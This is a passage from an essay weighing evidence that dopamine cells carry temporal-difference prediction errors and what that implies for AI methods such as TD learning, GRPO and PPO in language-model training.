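In a more natural task, Campbell and colleagues silenced the same part of the striatum with a drug. The dopamine response to expected water grew sharply and the response to the odour that predicted it shrank, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same. This is what should happen if the region supplies the expectation that the dopamine cells subtract. Responses to new odours didn't change, which suggests that the novelty response comes from elsewhere.

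Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, thought the study strengthened the prediction-error account, though he said it remains unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. Kauê Costa wanted to see the stimulation change an animal's choices, and Uchida himself said that reward learning also depends on other mechanisms.

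This is the best evidence that the subtraction in the TD equation has a physical counterpart. It is weaker evidence about what the brain is subtracting, because the circuit would presumably take the difference of whatever signal the D1 cells carried, even if it was not expected reward. Like the backward-shift finding, it comes from a small group of Harvard laboratories, so independent replications would be valuable.

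### Looking back from the reward

The most direct challenge comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. A TD learner estimates what will follow each situation. In Namboodiri's model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), an animal that receives juice instead looks back for what might have caused it. Dopamine signals that an event is meaningful enough to make looking back worthwhile.

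The two kinds of learning can lead to different conclusions. Suppose juice has followed a light all 20 times, and an experimenter then gives 20 drops without the light. Juice still follows the light every time, but the light now comes before only half of the juice. A learner that looks back from each reward should become less confident that the light causes juice.

ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all 11 tests that Namboodiri and his colleagues published in 2022, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. For example, when mice kept getting unexpected sugar, their dopamine response grew, as ANCCR predicted, whereas the classic model predicted that it would shrink. Namboodiri also argues that the original TD model is unrealistic because an animal would have to keep track of the time since every cue that might matter.

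Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, replied that when his group ran the same tests, prediction-error models could explain most of the data. He thinks the 2022 paper refuted one version of the theory, not the whole class. Namboodiri accepted the point but saw a problem in it, since no single version of the TD model explains all the known results. He told The Transmitter that "it can't be that for one paper, animals use one algorithm" and a different one for the next.

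A group including Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist who has long defended the prediction-error account, designed an experiment to distinguish the two models. Mice learned that a cue predicted reward, and then got extra rewards, which came without warning for some mice and after a second cue for others. In both groups the original cue now came before a smaller share of all rewards, so a model that works backward from each reward should predict a similar drop in response to that cue. But the mice's anticipatory licking and their dopamine response to the original cue fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

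A TD model can explain this through the value of waiting. If the light is worth 1 and the extra drops of juice raise the value of the time between trials from 0 to 0.4, the error when the light comes on falls from 1 to 0.6, although the light predicts juice as well as ever. The model has to give less value to waiting when a second cue announces the extra drops, and whether it does depends on how it represents the time between trials. The researchers found a representation that reproduced both results. Neural networks trained by TD learning developed a similar one on their own, which makes the choice of representation look less arbitrary.

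Supporters of looking back reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the design is elegant but the conclusion premature, because mice may treat two cues for the same reward as versions of one thing. Every announced reward would then still follow "a cue", and this general association would protect the original one. Each side can therefore explain the result, but supporters of looking back need an extra assumption about similar cues, and their opponents need one about the time between trials.

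Two other findings more clearly favour the idea that animals learn by looking back from rewards to the cues that preceded them. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* reports an experiment in which rats learned more than one cue-reward pairing before researchers weakened one of them. Dopamine responses to both that cue and its reward fell. A plain TD model wouldn't predict the smaller response to the reward, since a reward that the cue predicts less well should be more surprising.

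The other finding, reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, is that mice learn more from each reward the longer the gap between rewards. Suppose that in one hour some mice get 60 rewards, a minute apart, and others get 6, ten minutes apart. With a fixed learning rate of 0.05, the value of the cue would reach 0.95 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. But by this finding, the second group learns about ten times as much from each reward, so both groups learn about the same amount overall. A TD model could fit this by letting the learning rate grow with the gap, but it would then need a reason for the rate to change that way. A model in which animals learn by looking back from rewards provides one.

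### A signal for how fast to learn

Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington, at the Janelia Research Campus, think the TD account is wrong about which part of the learning rule dopamine supplies. Most earlier work used animals that were already well trained, but they studied mice learning a task from scratch and found that the mice didn't learn as the TD model predicts. A form of policy learning, which adjusts behaviour directly, described individual mice better. In their 2023 model, as The Transmitter describes it, dopamine signals the rate of learning. In the TD update, dopamine would then act more like the learning rate α than the error δ, and it would adjust a policy rather than a value.

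Coddington points out that dopamine cells usually keep responding to a reward after the animal has learned to expect it, when the TD error should be zero. He argues that the response shrinks rather than disappears because a learner that is nearly right should make smaller corrections. Dudman compares this to steering a boat, where large corrections make you overshoot. Amo and colleagues also saw the response to water shrink without disappearing, and suggest that the mice couldn't judge the delay exactly, so the timing of the water was always a little surprising. Both explanations are plausible.

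The rats that stopped getting sugar water are harder for Dudman and Coddington to explain. If dopamine only sped up whatever learning was under way, then stimulating the cells when the sugar water failed to arrive should have made the rats give up sooner. They gave up later, as expected if the burst cancelled a negative error. This counts against the simplest version of the learning-rate account, although the stimulation was strong and might act as a kind of reward in a fuller model.

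Paton thinks the brain could use policy learning in some areas and temporal-difference learning in the ventral tegmental area and striatum.

### Learning about things that aren't rewards

Other experiments, which use sensory preconditioning, suggest that dopamine also helps animals learn facts that have no value to them at the time. If an animal experiences a sound followed by a light, with no reward, and later learns that food follows the light, it will often look for food when it hears the sound. It must have learned the link between the sound and the light before either was associated with food.

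Researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse and several universities combined this procedure with blocking in 2017. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. Then A and a new cue, C, came together before X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C. But in 18 rats the researchers made dopamine cells fire for two seconds at the start of X. After learning that X predicted sugar pellets, these rats went to the food cup more often for C than for another blocked cue that had not been paired with stimulation, while 19 control rats treated the two cues alike. In a second experiment, silencing dopamine cells between two neutral cues kept rats from learning the link between them as they normally would.

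A defender of the TD account could argue that the rats approached the food cup because the burst had attached value to C, making C itself feel good. To test this, the researchers made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. These rats responded less to C than rats that had been ill at another time. If C had gained its value before the rats ever ate the pellets in the experiment, making the pellets unappealing shouldn't reduce that value. But it should reduce responding that depends on knowing that C leads to X and X leads to pellets. The test had only five rats per group, but its result fits a later paper, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. In that paper's three experiments, cues that came before dopamine stimulation became associated with the events that followed but didn't gain value.

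The 2017 stimulation lasted longer than a natural peak, and the researchers acknowledged that neutral cues normally produce weaker dopamine responses than rewards do. The silencing experiment partly addresses this concern because it removed whatever natural signal there was.

Gershman and two co-authors responded in 2018 by proposing that the learner predicts many features of what is coming, such as reward, a sweet taste or a flash of light, and computes the same kind of error for each. If it expects no light and a light appears, the error for light is 1 even if the light is worth nothing. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which dopamine cells respond when an expected reward changes to a different one of similar size, which an error about value alone wouldn't explain. They write that some findings, including learning without any reinforcement, seem impossible to reconcile with the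 standard account, and they expect the field either to improve that account substantially or to abandon it.

For arguments about AI, this is probably the most important challenge. The 1997 recordings became famous as evidence for learning from reward. If the same cells also teach an animal that one neutral event follows another, part of what they do looks more like the self-supervised prediction that LeCun and Hinton thought accounted for most learning.

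### Cells that do different things

Early recordings suggested that dopamine cells all broadcast the same number. Later ones found much more variety, beyond the differences in optimism that distributional learning would explain. Daw told The Transmitter that when a collaborator brought him puzzling recordings from mice in a virtual maze, he advised fitting them to the standard model, but the fit didn't work. Some cells responded to visual cues, and others to movement or to what the animal was working out.

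Dopamine signals vary partly according to where the cells send them. The classic pattern is clearest in cells that project to the ventral striatum. The 2017 Harvard paper found that signals in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, didn't look like reward prediction errors, and other researchers report that cells projecting there respond to threats and help mice avoid them. Others have found action prediction errors there, which reflect the difference between the action an animal takes and the action its habits predicted. Suppose a mouse turns left at a sound, and its habit predicted a left turn with strength 0.2. The error is 0.8, and learning from it strengthens the habit whether or not the turn was rewarded. Such a signal could turn repeated behaviour into habit without any estimate of value, but something else, such as ordinary reward learning, would still be needed to make the mouse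 repeat the useful action.

Daw and his colleagues proposed an explanation for the varied responses in the maze that keeps TD learning. In their vector model, published in 2024, the striatum doesn't store one value. Each channel handles one feature of the situation and contributes part of the value, and each dopamine cell computes an error for its own channel:

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

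Here N is the number of channels, and the δᵢ sum to the ordinary TD error. Suppose a mouse takes a step, and the contribution of its position rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while that of the visual evidence falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With no reward and γ = 1, the position cell has an error of 0.2 and the vision cell has an error of −0.2. The total is 0, as the classic theory requires, but someone recording either cell alone would see a response to position or to vision. When a reward arrives, every channel gets a share of it, so the cells respond much more alike. As in this example, the recorded cells differ more before the reward than when it arrives.

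The model also made a prediction that the researchers could check in recordings they already had. In the maze, towers appeared on the left and right, and the mouse had to turn towards the side with more. If cells that respond to towers carry part of a prediction error, they should respond more to a tower on the side that already has more, because such a tower makes a correct choice more likely. The recordings showed this effect strongly. Dudman reasonably objects that the model fits the recordings only qualitatively, but a plain response to the sight of a tower would not depend on which side had more.

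Other results show that the signal depends on what matters to the animal at the time. Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell, which had earlier found dopamine signals for errors in a songbird's singing, offered thirsty male birds water while a female was responding to their song. The males' dopamine cells stopped responding to the water and to their own singing, and responded to her call instead. Erin Calipari's laboratory at Vanderbilt found that mice released dopamine after foot shocks as well as rewards, and released the most for anything new. The laboratory argues that dopamine tracks novelty. The changing responses in songbirds could still be prediction errors if the bird's reward function depends on its situation. The response to shocks is harder to explain as a prediction error, unless it reflects a separate system for threats like the one in the tail of the striatum.

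### Ramps, and how far the theory can stretch

The longest-running dispute is about dopamine ramps. Experiments since 2013 have found that dopamine in the ventral striatum rises steadily as a rat or mouse approaches a reward it fully expects. But a trained TD learner should have no prediction errors along the way, so some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer.

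Gershman showed that a TD error can ramp too if value rises steeply enough. With γ = 0.9 and values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four successive points, the errors are 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, then 1.6, then 3.2. Virtual-reality experiments supported him. When researchers teleported mice closer to the reward, dopamine rose briefly, and the size of the rise depended on the distance skipped. This fits a signal for changes in value better than one for value itself. But TD learning should correct these errors until they disappear, so the model needs an explanation for why the brain's value estimates stay so steep.

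Some modellers have since suggested that a planning system supplies the reason. The animal has a slowly learned stored value and a quickly inferred one, which it works out from a map of its surroundings. The inferred value enters the error only through the next state:

δ = r + γ × (mix of inferred and stored value of next state) − stored value of current state

While the stored values lag behind, the error grows as the animal nears the reward. The model therefore predicts that the ramps will fade once the stored values have caught up. In mice running back and forth on a track, the ramps did fade with long training, and they returned when the rewards changed. If the model is right, dopamine carries an error that a world model helps to compute, and the distinction between model-free and model-based learning is even less sharp than Jensen's introduction suggested.

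ANCCR has its own explanation of dopamine ramps, and it predicted that whether they occur would depend on the time between trials. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports this dependence. Accounts that consider only the approach to the reward would need to be extended to explain it.

Another revision drops the single discount factor. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* reports that individual dopamine cells in mice discount the future at different rates. This could help distinguish rewards that a single cell would value equally. A cell with γ = 0.5 per second values both 1 drop of water in 2 seconds and 4 drops in 4 seconds at 0.25, while a cell with γ = 0.9 values them at 0.81 and 2.62.

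In a 2024 article, Gershman and several colleagues argued that the theory remains a useful account of dopamine if it allows for ramps and for generalisation between similar cues. He told The Transmitter that he would drop it at once if shown strong enough evidence. Namboodiri worries that a theory with so much freedom could fit anything. His concern is reasonable, because TD modellers can choose the states, discount rates and channels, which makes a good fit after the fact weak evidence. But Gershman's position also has support. Many TD models predicted the backward shift long before anyone observed it, and the response below the resting level in Campbell and colleagues' experiment follows from the equation without any choice of states.

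These experiments best support a fairly narrow version of the signal claim, that many dopamine cells projecting to the ventral striatum carry something close to a TD error and that this signal can cause learning. It is much less certain that the error concerns only reward, or that the rest of the dopamine system works the same way. Mesa quotes Namboodiri as saying that the Harvard circuit results do not "totally rule out" his own model, which also involves a difference between successive values.

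The rival accounts would affect the arguments about AI quite differently. The table shows what would happen to the other three claims if each account were right.

| If dopamine mainly carries… | Component claim | Sufficiency claim | Values claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal to look back for causes | The brain no longer supports TD learning, and supports an algorithm that looks back from meaningful events | Unaffected, because it concerns the goal and not the method | Arguments that reward strengthens whatever came before it mostly survive, but events other than rewards could do the same |
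| A learning rate for a policy | Support moves from TD learning to direct policy learning | Unaffected | People become a better comparison for Turner's argument, which covers learners that adjust a policy directly |
| Errors about any feature, including neutral ones | TD-like errors gain a wider role, as a way to learn a world model | Not refuted, but the dopamine system becomes an example of learning that reward does not drive | Weaker, because learning through dopamine need not be learning from reward |
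| Action prediction errors, in some areas | TD learning keeps its place elsewhere, beside a separate system for habits | Slightly weaker as a description of animals, since some habits form without value | Some human habits would reveal little about the effects of reward |
| Vector errors that add up to a TD error | Survives, with the same algorithm spread over many cells | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected, though separate errors that trained separate circuits would be closer to Byrnes's model |
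| Novelty or salience | Loses its main evidence | Unaffected | Loses most of its support from dopamine, though people would still be an example of what learning produces |

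## Is a match with the brain evidence for an AI method?

Suppose the narrow version of the signal claim is right, and many dopamine cells carry something close to a TD error. The component claim goes further, from what brains do to what belongs in a machine. Hassabis and colleagues think such a match strongly supports an algorithm. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to estimate how strong that support can be.

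### How far a match moves the odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are a claim's odds before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

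This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate how strongly the evidence that the brains researchers have recorded from use TD learning supports the claim that TD is essential to general intelligence. If TD were essential, the probability that these brains use it would be 0.9. It is below 1 because the recordings come from animals like monkeys and mice, which might lack something that people have. If TD were not essential, the probability would be 0.6, because the brains might well use it anyway to help an animal find food. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

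| Belief before the match | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Belief after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 86% |

Finding no match would have moved the odds further than finding a match did. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which would lower a 50% probability to 20%.

The most important figure is the 0.6, the probability that brains would use TD even if general intelligence did not require it. Raising the 0.9 to its maximum of 1 would increase the ratio only to 1.67. For the match to multiply the odds by 10, the 0.6 would have to fall to 0.1 or less.

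The precision of the match doesn't help here, although it is probably what impresses people. Dudhabhate and Costa write that very few findings about nerve cells fit a theory so strikingly at first glance. Such a close fit is good evidence for the signal claim, since cells would be unlikely to follow the equation by coincidence. But the recordings would be exactly the same if the brain used TD only to learn about juice.

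### TD's origin in conditioning experiments

TD came partly from the study of animals, so finding it in their brains is less surprising than an independent match would be. Psychologists had studied conditioning since Pavlov, and in the 1970s the Rescorla–Wagner model summarised many of their results. In this model, an animal learns about a cue in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the animal predicted. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas says in *What Is Intelligence?* that Sutton aimed to turn existing mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning into a machine learning algorithm. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Barto also says that TD is "based on animal learning theory", in which things that predict reward come to act as rewards themselves.

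The brain produces the behaviour that those models describe, so Sutton and Barto were partly copying the brain's output. If a cook works out a recipe by tasting a restaurant's soup and later learns that the restaurant uses the same ingredients, the match is good evidence of the cook's palate but much weaker evidence of whether this is the best way to make soup.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) gives the usual defence, that he and others developed the algorithms "in total absence of any knowledge" of how dopamine cells behave. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers did know how animals behave. Barto also concludes that the algorithms capture something significant about how brains process reward, but the component claim is about machines.

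A better defence is that engineers reached much the same idea without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that adjusted its score for a board position towards the score of the positions it expected to reach later. Claude Shannon's suggestions about computer chess seem to have inspired him. In the same decade the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which works out the best decision at one stage from the values of the stages after it. Barto found no sign that Samuel and Bellman knew of each other's work. Ian Witten published what looks like the first TD rule in 1977, as part of an adaptive controller, and Sutton and Barto came across it in 1981, while finishing their own method. Chris Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he arrived at Q-learning by thinking of RL as dynamic programming done in small steps.

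Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, also thinks animal experiments contributed little to TD. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both explain largely the same experiments, but only the later one uses TD. He argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto might have found TD by 1981. Their understanding of the engineering problem is what changed in between.

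This helps the argument from validation but weakens TD as an example of neuroscience inspiring AI, though Hassabis and colleagues also present it as one.

The engineering history is good evidence that TD is a natural solution to the problem of delayed results. But any animal that must wait for its rewards has this problem, even one with limited intelligence, so the match with the brain is less surprising whether or not TD is essential to general intelligence.

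### Flies learn with dopamine too

Fruit flies are a useful check on the figure of 0.6 because nobody thinks they have general intelligence. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) put single flies in a Y-shaped chamber with a different smell in each of two arms. When a fly chose the right smell, a half-second pulse of red light switched on its sugar-sensing cells, so it tasted sugar without being given any. The flies had no consistent preference during 60 trials without reward, and then quickly came to prefer the rewarded smell. Flies that lacked a dopamine receptor in certain cells of the mushroom body, their learning centre, showed no detectable learning.

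In a harder version, both smells sometimes brought reward, and the chances changed every 80 trials. The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each smell, as monkeys and mice do. They took 15 to 20 trials to adjust to a change, longer than an animal that remembered only the last result would need. Rajagopalan and colleagues explain this with a learning rule that compares reward with an expectation built up from past rewards.

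This resembles a reward prediction error but has no temporal difference. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, write that there was only indirect evidence that the fly's dopamine cells signal prediction errors, and that insects show blocking less clearly than mammals. They built a model of the mushroom body in which the error is the difference in firing between two groups of dopamine cells, one for reward and one for punishment. The model sometimes failed to show blocking even though it learned from prediction errors, so weak blocking in real flies doesn't rule such errors out.

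Even a fly larva, with only about 120 dopamine cells, has this kind of system. Eight of those cells reach the mushroom body, and some of the eight encode sugar reward. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* compares this arrangement with the one in mammals and suggests there may be only a few efficient circuit designs for such problems.

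In adult flies, dopamine's effect on learning can be the opposite of its immediate effect. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, activated all the reward-encoding dopamine cells at once. The flies avoided this activation as it happened, but it still made the accompanying cues attractive to them later. Dopamine's role as a teaching signal therefore seems either to be very old or to have evolved more than once.

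The defenders can reply that an essential part of general intelligence may also be present in animals that lack the other parts. Bicycles have wheels, but cars still need them. This reply is correct, so flies don't count against the component claim, but they make the match in mammals less informative. If someone raises the 0.6 to 0.8 because of the flies, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.125, and a belief of 50% rises only to 53%.

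### Good methods that the brain may not use

A match with the brain would be stronger evidence for an AI method if successful methods usually had one. But backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, has no established equivalent in the brain. It sends corrections backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, whereas nerve fibres mostly carry signals one way.

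Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and his colleagues were training multi-layer networks by reinforcement learning before backpropagation appeared. Backpropagation turned out to be much faster, although it looked less like what the brain does. Barto added that he doesn't think many people consider it biologically plausible.

People often cite convolutional networks, which long dominated computer vision, as a success for brain-inspired AI. Their design came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the visual cortex of cats, but Gershman points out that it contradicted those recordings. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, whereas Hubel and Wiesel found that cells responded to areas of different shapes and sizes, ranging from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. The unrealistic assumption was useful because it reduced the number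 of weights. A filter with 9 weights, applied at 10,000 positions, needs only 9 weights if every position shares them, but 90,000 if each position has its own.

Brains also work under limits that computers don't have. Gershman once told the directors of a new Harvard institute for the study of intelligence that if they wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all the brain needs. They didn't take his suggestion. Chips that imitate the brain's spikes use much less energy, but most AI researchers find other methods more convenient and effective. A match with the brain is probably better evidence for a method when the goal is to save energy than when it is to build the most capable system.

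### Which comparisons people report

A paper reporting that the brain matches a known algorithm is a good paper, while one reporting that mice don't seem to use some minor optimisation algorithm is unlikely to be published. Neuroscientists also need a theory before they can recognise a pattern, and Gershman notes that they have usually borrowed their theories from other fields, such as information theory and statistics. They will therefore tend to find algorithms that engineers have already developed. For example, Schultz and colleagues explained the recordings in their 1993 paper by attention and motivation until TD provided another interpretation.

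The match also depends on the choice of experiment. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly conform to a simple TD model in tasks the model can solve, and that the model's limits show up when animals do something more complicated.

A loose standard for what counts as a match has a similar effect. Hassabis and colleagues count attention as an idea that AI took from neuroscience. They describe networks that look at an image in a series of glimpses, as a primate's visual system moves from one object to another. The attention in today's language models compares each word with all the earlier ones in parallel, instead of focusing on one at a time. People would disagree about whether that is a match.

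We can estimate the size of the effect with more invented numbers. Suppose neuroscientists report a match with probability 0.95 if the brain uses TD and 0.3 if it doesn't. If TD is essential, the chance of a reported match is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. If it isn't, the chance is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.28, and a 50% belief that TD is essential rises to 56%.

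Dopamine researchers have published plenty of mismatches, and Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic resemblance to prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, so the figure of 0.3 is probably too high for this case. Selective reporting is a bigger problem for the general rule that a match with the brain predicts success in AI. Testing that rule would require listing successful and unsuccessful AI methods and counting how many of each have a match. The unsuccessful methods matter as much to this count, but people remember them less.

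### A guide to where to put effort

Defenders of the component claim can accept all of this and still find the match useful. Hassabis and colleagues offered it as a guide to where to spend research money, and a guide can help without proving anything. Gershman, who is sceptical about how much AI owes to neuroscience, also sees value in such matches. He calls it "a pretty good clue", at least for building humanlike intelligence, when engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. He says a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, but can help when existing AI benchmarks don't distinguish well between candidates.

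Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same and each have an estimated 30% chance of success. If one turns out to match the brain, and the match is evidence of success with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, its chance rises to 39% and the laboratory should choose it. If the other project had a 50% chance because it did well in tests, the match would not change the laboratory's choice.

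This defence seems right, but it gives the match a much smaller role than Dabney and Kurth-Nelson did when they said a match in mice had increased their confidence in the direction of AI research. The match is useful as a tie-breaker while the engineering evidence is poor, but less so as that evidence improves.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from engineering evidence alone. He thinks the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. He says researchers keep building in their own understanding of a problem, which helps for a while and then holds them back. The two methods he thinks seem to scale without limit are search and learning.

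Sutton's chess example bears on the argument from the brain. When a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess were dismayed. They objected that people didn't play by brute force. They preferred their own methods because those resembled human thinking, but that resemblance was a poor guide to which method would win. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

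Sutton's bitter lesson does not count against TD learning. He objects to building the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, into AI systems, and wants researchers to build in methods that can discover such things, as TD can. He also says that learning a value function by self-play was important in Go. But he favors TD because it scales with computing power. If that is the test, a researcher can check whether a method scales without asking whether dopamine cells do something similar.

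### From backgammon to language models

TD did well by that test early on. TD-Gammon, which surprised Barto, learned to play backgammon near the level of the best human players with little built-in knowledge of the game. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto estimates that conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the time. TD-Gammon could learn from upwards of a million games against itself because it concentrated on positions that arise in play. It also used backpropagation to train its network, so TD's best early success depended on a method with no known match in the brain.

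DQN used TD errors to learn Atari games, but the Go programs relied mainly on search and the final results of games. Agüera y Arcas thinks this kind of limit on TD is a reason to doubt that dopamine's resemblance to TD explains human learning. He points out that people have no trouble with advanced board games that TD cannot learn on its own.

Language models are first pretrained to predict text, which involves no reward and is usually the longest stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which at first served mainly to make answers more like the ones people preferred. Sutton doubts that language models are really intelligent, but he accepts in Communications of the ACM that they use the tools of RL, both for learning from human feedback and for what he thinks people mistakenly call reasoning.

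The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave the clearest public demonstration of what the second stage can add. DeepSeek's researchers trained one version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning alone. A program checked each final answer and rewarded the model if the answer was right. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage for R1 at about $294,000, compared with nearly $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model, so RL accounted for about 5% of the total. The share can be much larger, and in July 2025 the American company xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computing for RL as for pretraining.

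The 5% doesn't measure how much RL contributed, because the two stages depend on each other. Suppose the model tries each question 16 times and learns by comparing the right answers with the wrong ones. If it has a 16% chance of success on each try, at least one try will succeed on about 94% of questions. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that happens on fewer than 2% of questions, and on the rest there is nothing to compare. Pretraining made the model good enough for reward to be useful, and reward then greatly improved skills that pretraining had produced only unreliably.

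### What GRPO and PPO keep of the dopamine match

R1's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adjusts the policy directly. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward r. Each answer's score is then:

score = (r − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

A positive score makes every word of the answer more likely, and a negative score makes every word less likely. Dividing by the spread only keeps the scores on a similar scale. The numerator is a reward prediction error, with the group's average as the expected reward.

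GRPO matches the dopamine cells' responses to juice, but not their response to the light. If one answer out of ten is right, it gets a large positive score, like the burst when a monkey gets unexpected juice. If every answer is right, the scores are all zero, as when the juice is fully expected. If nine out of ten are right, the wrong one gets a large negative score, like the dip when juice fails to arrive. GRPO has no value function to estimate how well a half-finished answer is going, so it can't produce the burst at the light, which is the reason for comparing dopamine with TD.

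GRPO treats a whole answer as one trial, which in this respect makes it closer to the Rescorla–Wagner model than to TD. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the Rescorla–Wagner model has no definition of time and applies only to whole trials. The flies seem to store an expectation, but GRPO works out a new one for each question from the other answers in the group. An animal could not do this because it can't live through the same moment 16 times.

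The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), normally includes a critic, a second network that estimates the value of the answer so far. The critic makes a TD error possible at every word:

δ = r + γV(answer with the next word) − V(answer so far)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. It makes a good start, then a mistake, then notices the mistake and gets the right answer. The table shows the credit for each step, using γ = 1 and invented values for the critic. The GRPO column leaves out the division by the spread and assumes that 40% of the group's answers were right.

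| Step | Value before | Value after | TD error alone | PPO with λ = 0.95 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Mistake | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Correction and right answer | 0.3 | Reward of 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Only the TD error penalises the mistake. PPO usually combines the TD error at each step with the errors at later steps, and λ sets how much the later ones count. At λ = 0 it uses the TD error alone. At λ = 1 the changes in value between steps cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the value before the step. Developers often set λ to 0.95, which is close to 1, so the mistake in this example still gets some credit. PPO with a critic therefore contains both a prediction error and a temporal difference, but at a common setting the temporal difference has fairly little effect.

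GRPO leaves out the critic mainly to save memory and computing, since the critic is often as large as the model. DeepSeek's researchers also reported that it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished answers accurately. Their decision is informative because they could have kept the critic, the part of RL most like the dopamine system, and they got very good results without it.

This result can go into the same calculation as the match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method without TD would do this well at mathematics with probability 0.3 if TD were essential to general intelligence, and 0.8 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.375. Someone whose confidence that TD is essential rose from 50% to 60% because of the match would now fall to 36%. The first probability is as high as 0.3 because skill at mathematics is only part of general intelligence, and a defender of TD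 could reasonably argue for a higher figure.

The weaker claim, that TD is a useful part of an AI design, is much easier to defend. GRPO gives the same credit to every word, which is tolerable when an answer takes a few minutes and the model can try it many times. An agent that works on a piece of software for a day takes thousands of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and repeating the whole day 16 times takes a lot of computation. TD was designed to solve this problem of delayed reward. If critics turn out to help a great deal on such tasks, that would be much stronger evidence for the weaker claim than the dopamine recordings are.

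## How much of the brain's learning is driven by reward?

DeepSeek could report that about 5% of R1's training cost went on reinforcement learning. Nobody has a comparable figure for the brain, and it isn't obvious what such a figure should count. LeCun and Hinton counted the bits that reach the learner. A neuroscientist might instead count the connections that change because of reward, or the brain areas where they change, and a psychologist might ask what an animal fails to do without reward. These measures can produce very different results for the same animal.

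Suppose a rat explores a maze with 14 junctions, where one path at each junction leads onward and the other to a dead end. Knowing the right path at every junction takes 14 bits, and finding food in the end box adds one more. Suppose, for illustration, that exploring changes 9,000 connections in the cortex and hippocampus, and that the food changes another 1,000 in the striatum. The rat keeps wandering into dead ends until it finds the food, and from the next day it runs straight there.

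| What one counts | Part due to the food | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information learned | 1 of 15 bits | 7% |
| Connections changed | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% |
| Brain regions changed | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Improvement in running the maze | All of it | 100% |

Someone could say that reward drove 7% of this rat's learning, or all of it, without getting any fact wrong, because the share depends on what is counted. Counting by brain region is especially unreliable, since a region's share of the brain depends on how its size is measured. The cortex is most of the human brain by weight but holds only about a fifth of its nerve cells, because most are in the cerebellum.

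The word "driven" is also ambiguous. Reward might determine whether a connection strengthens or weakens, or it might only permit a change that some other signal directs. It might also have no direct effect on connections and only lead the animal to places where it learns by looking around.

### Learning a maze without food

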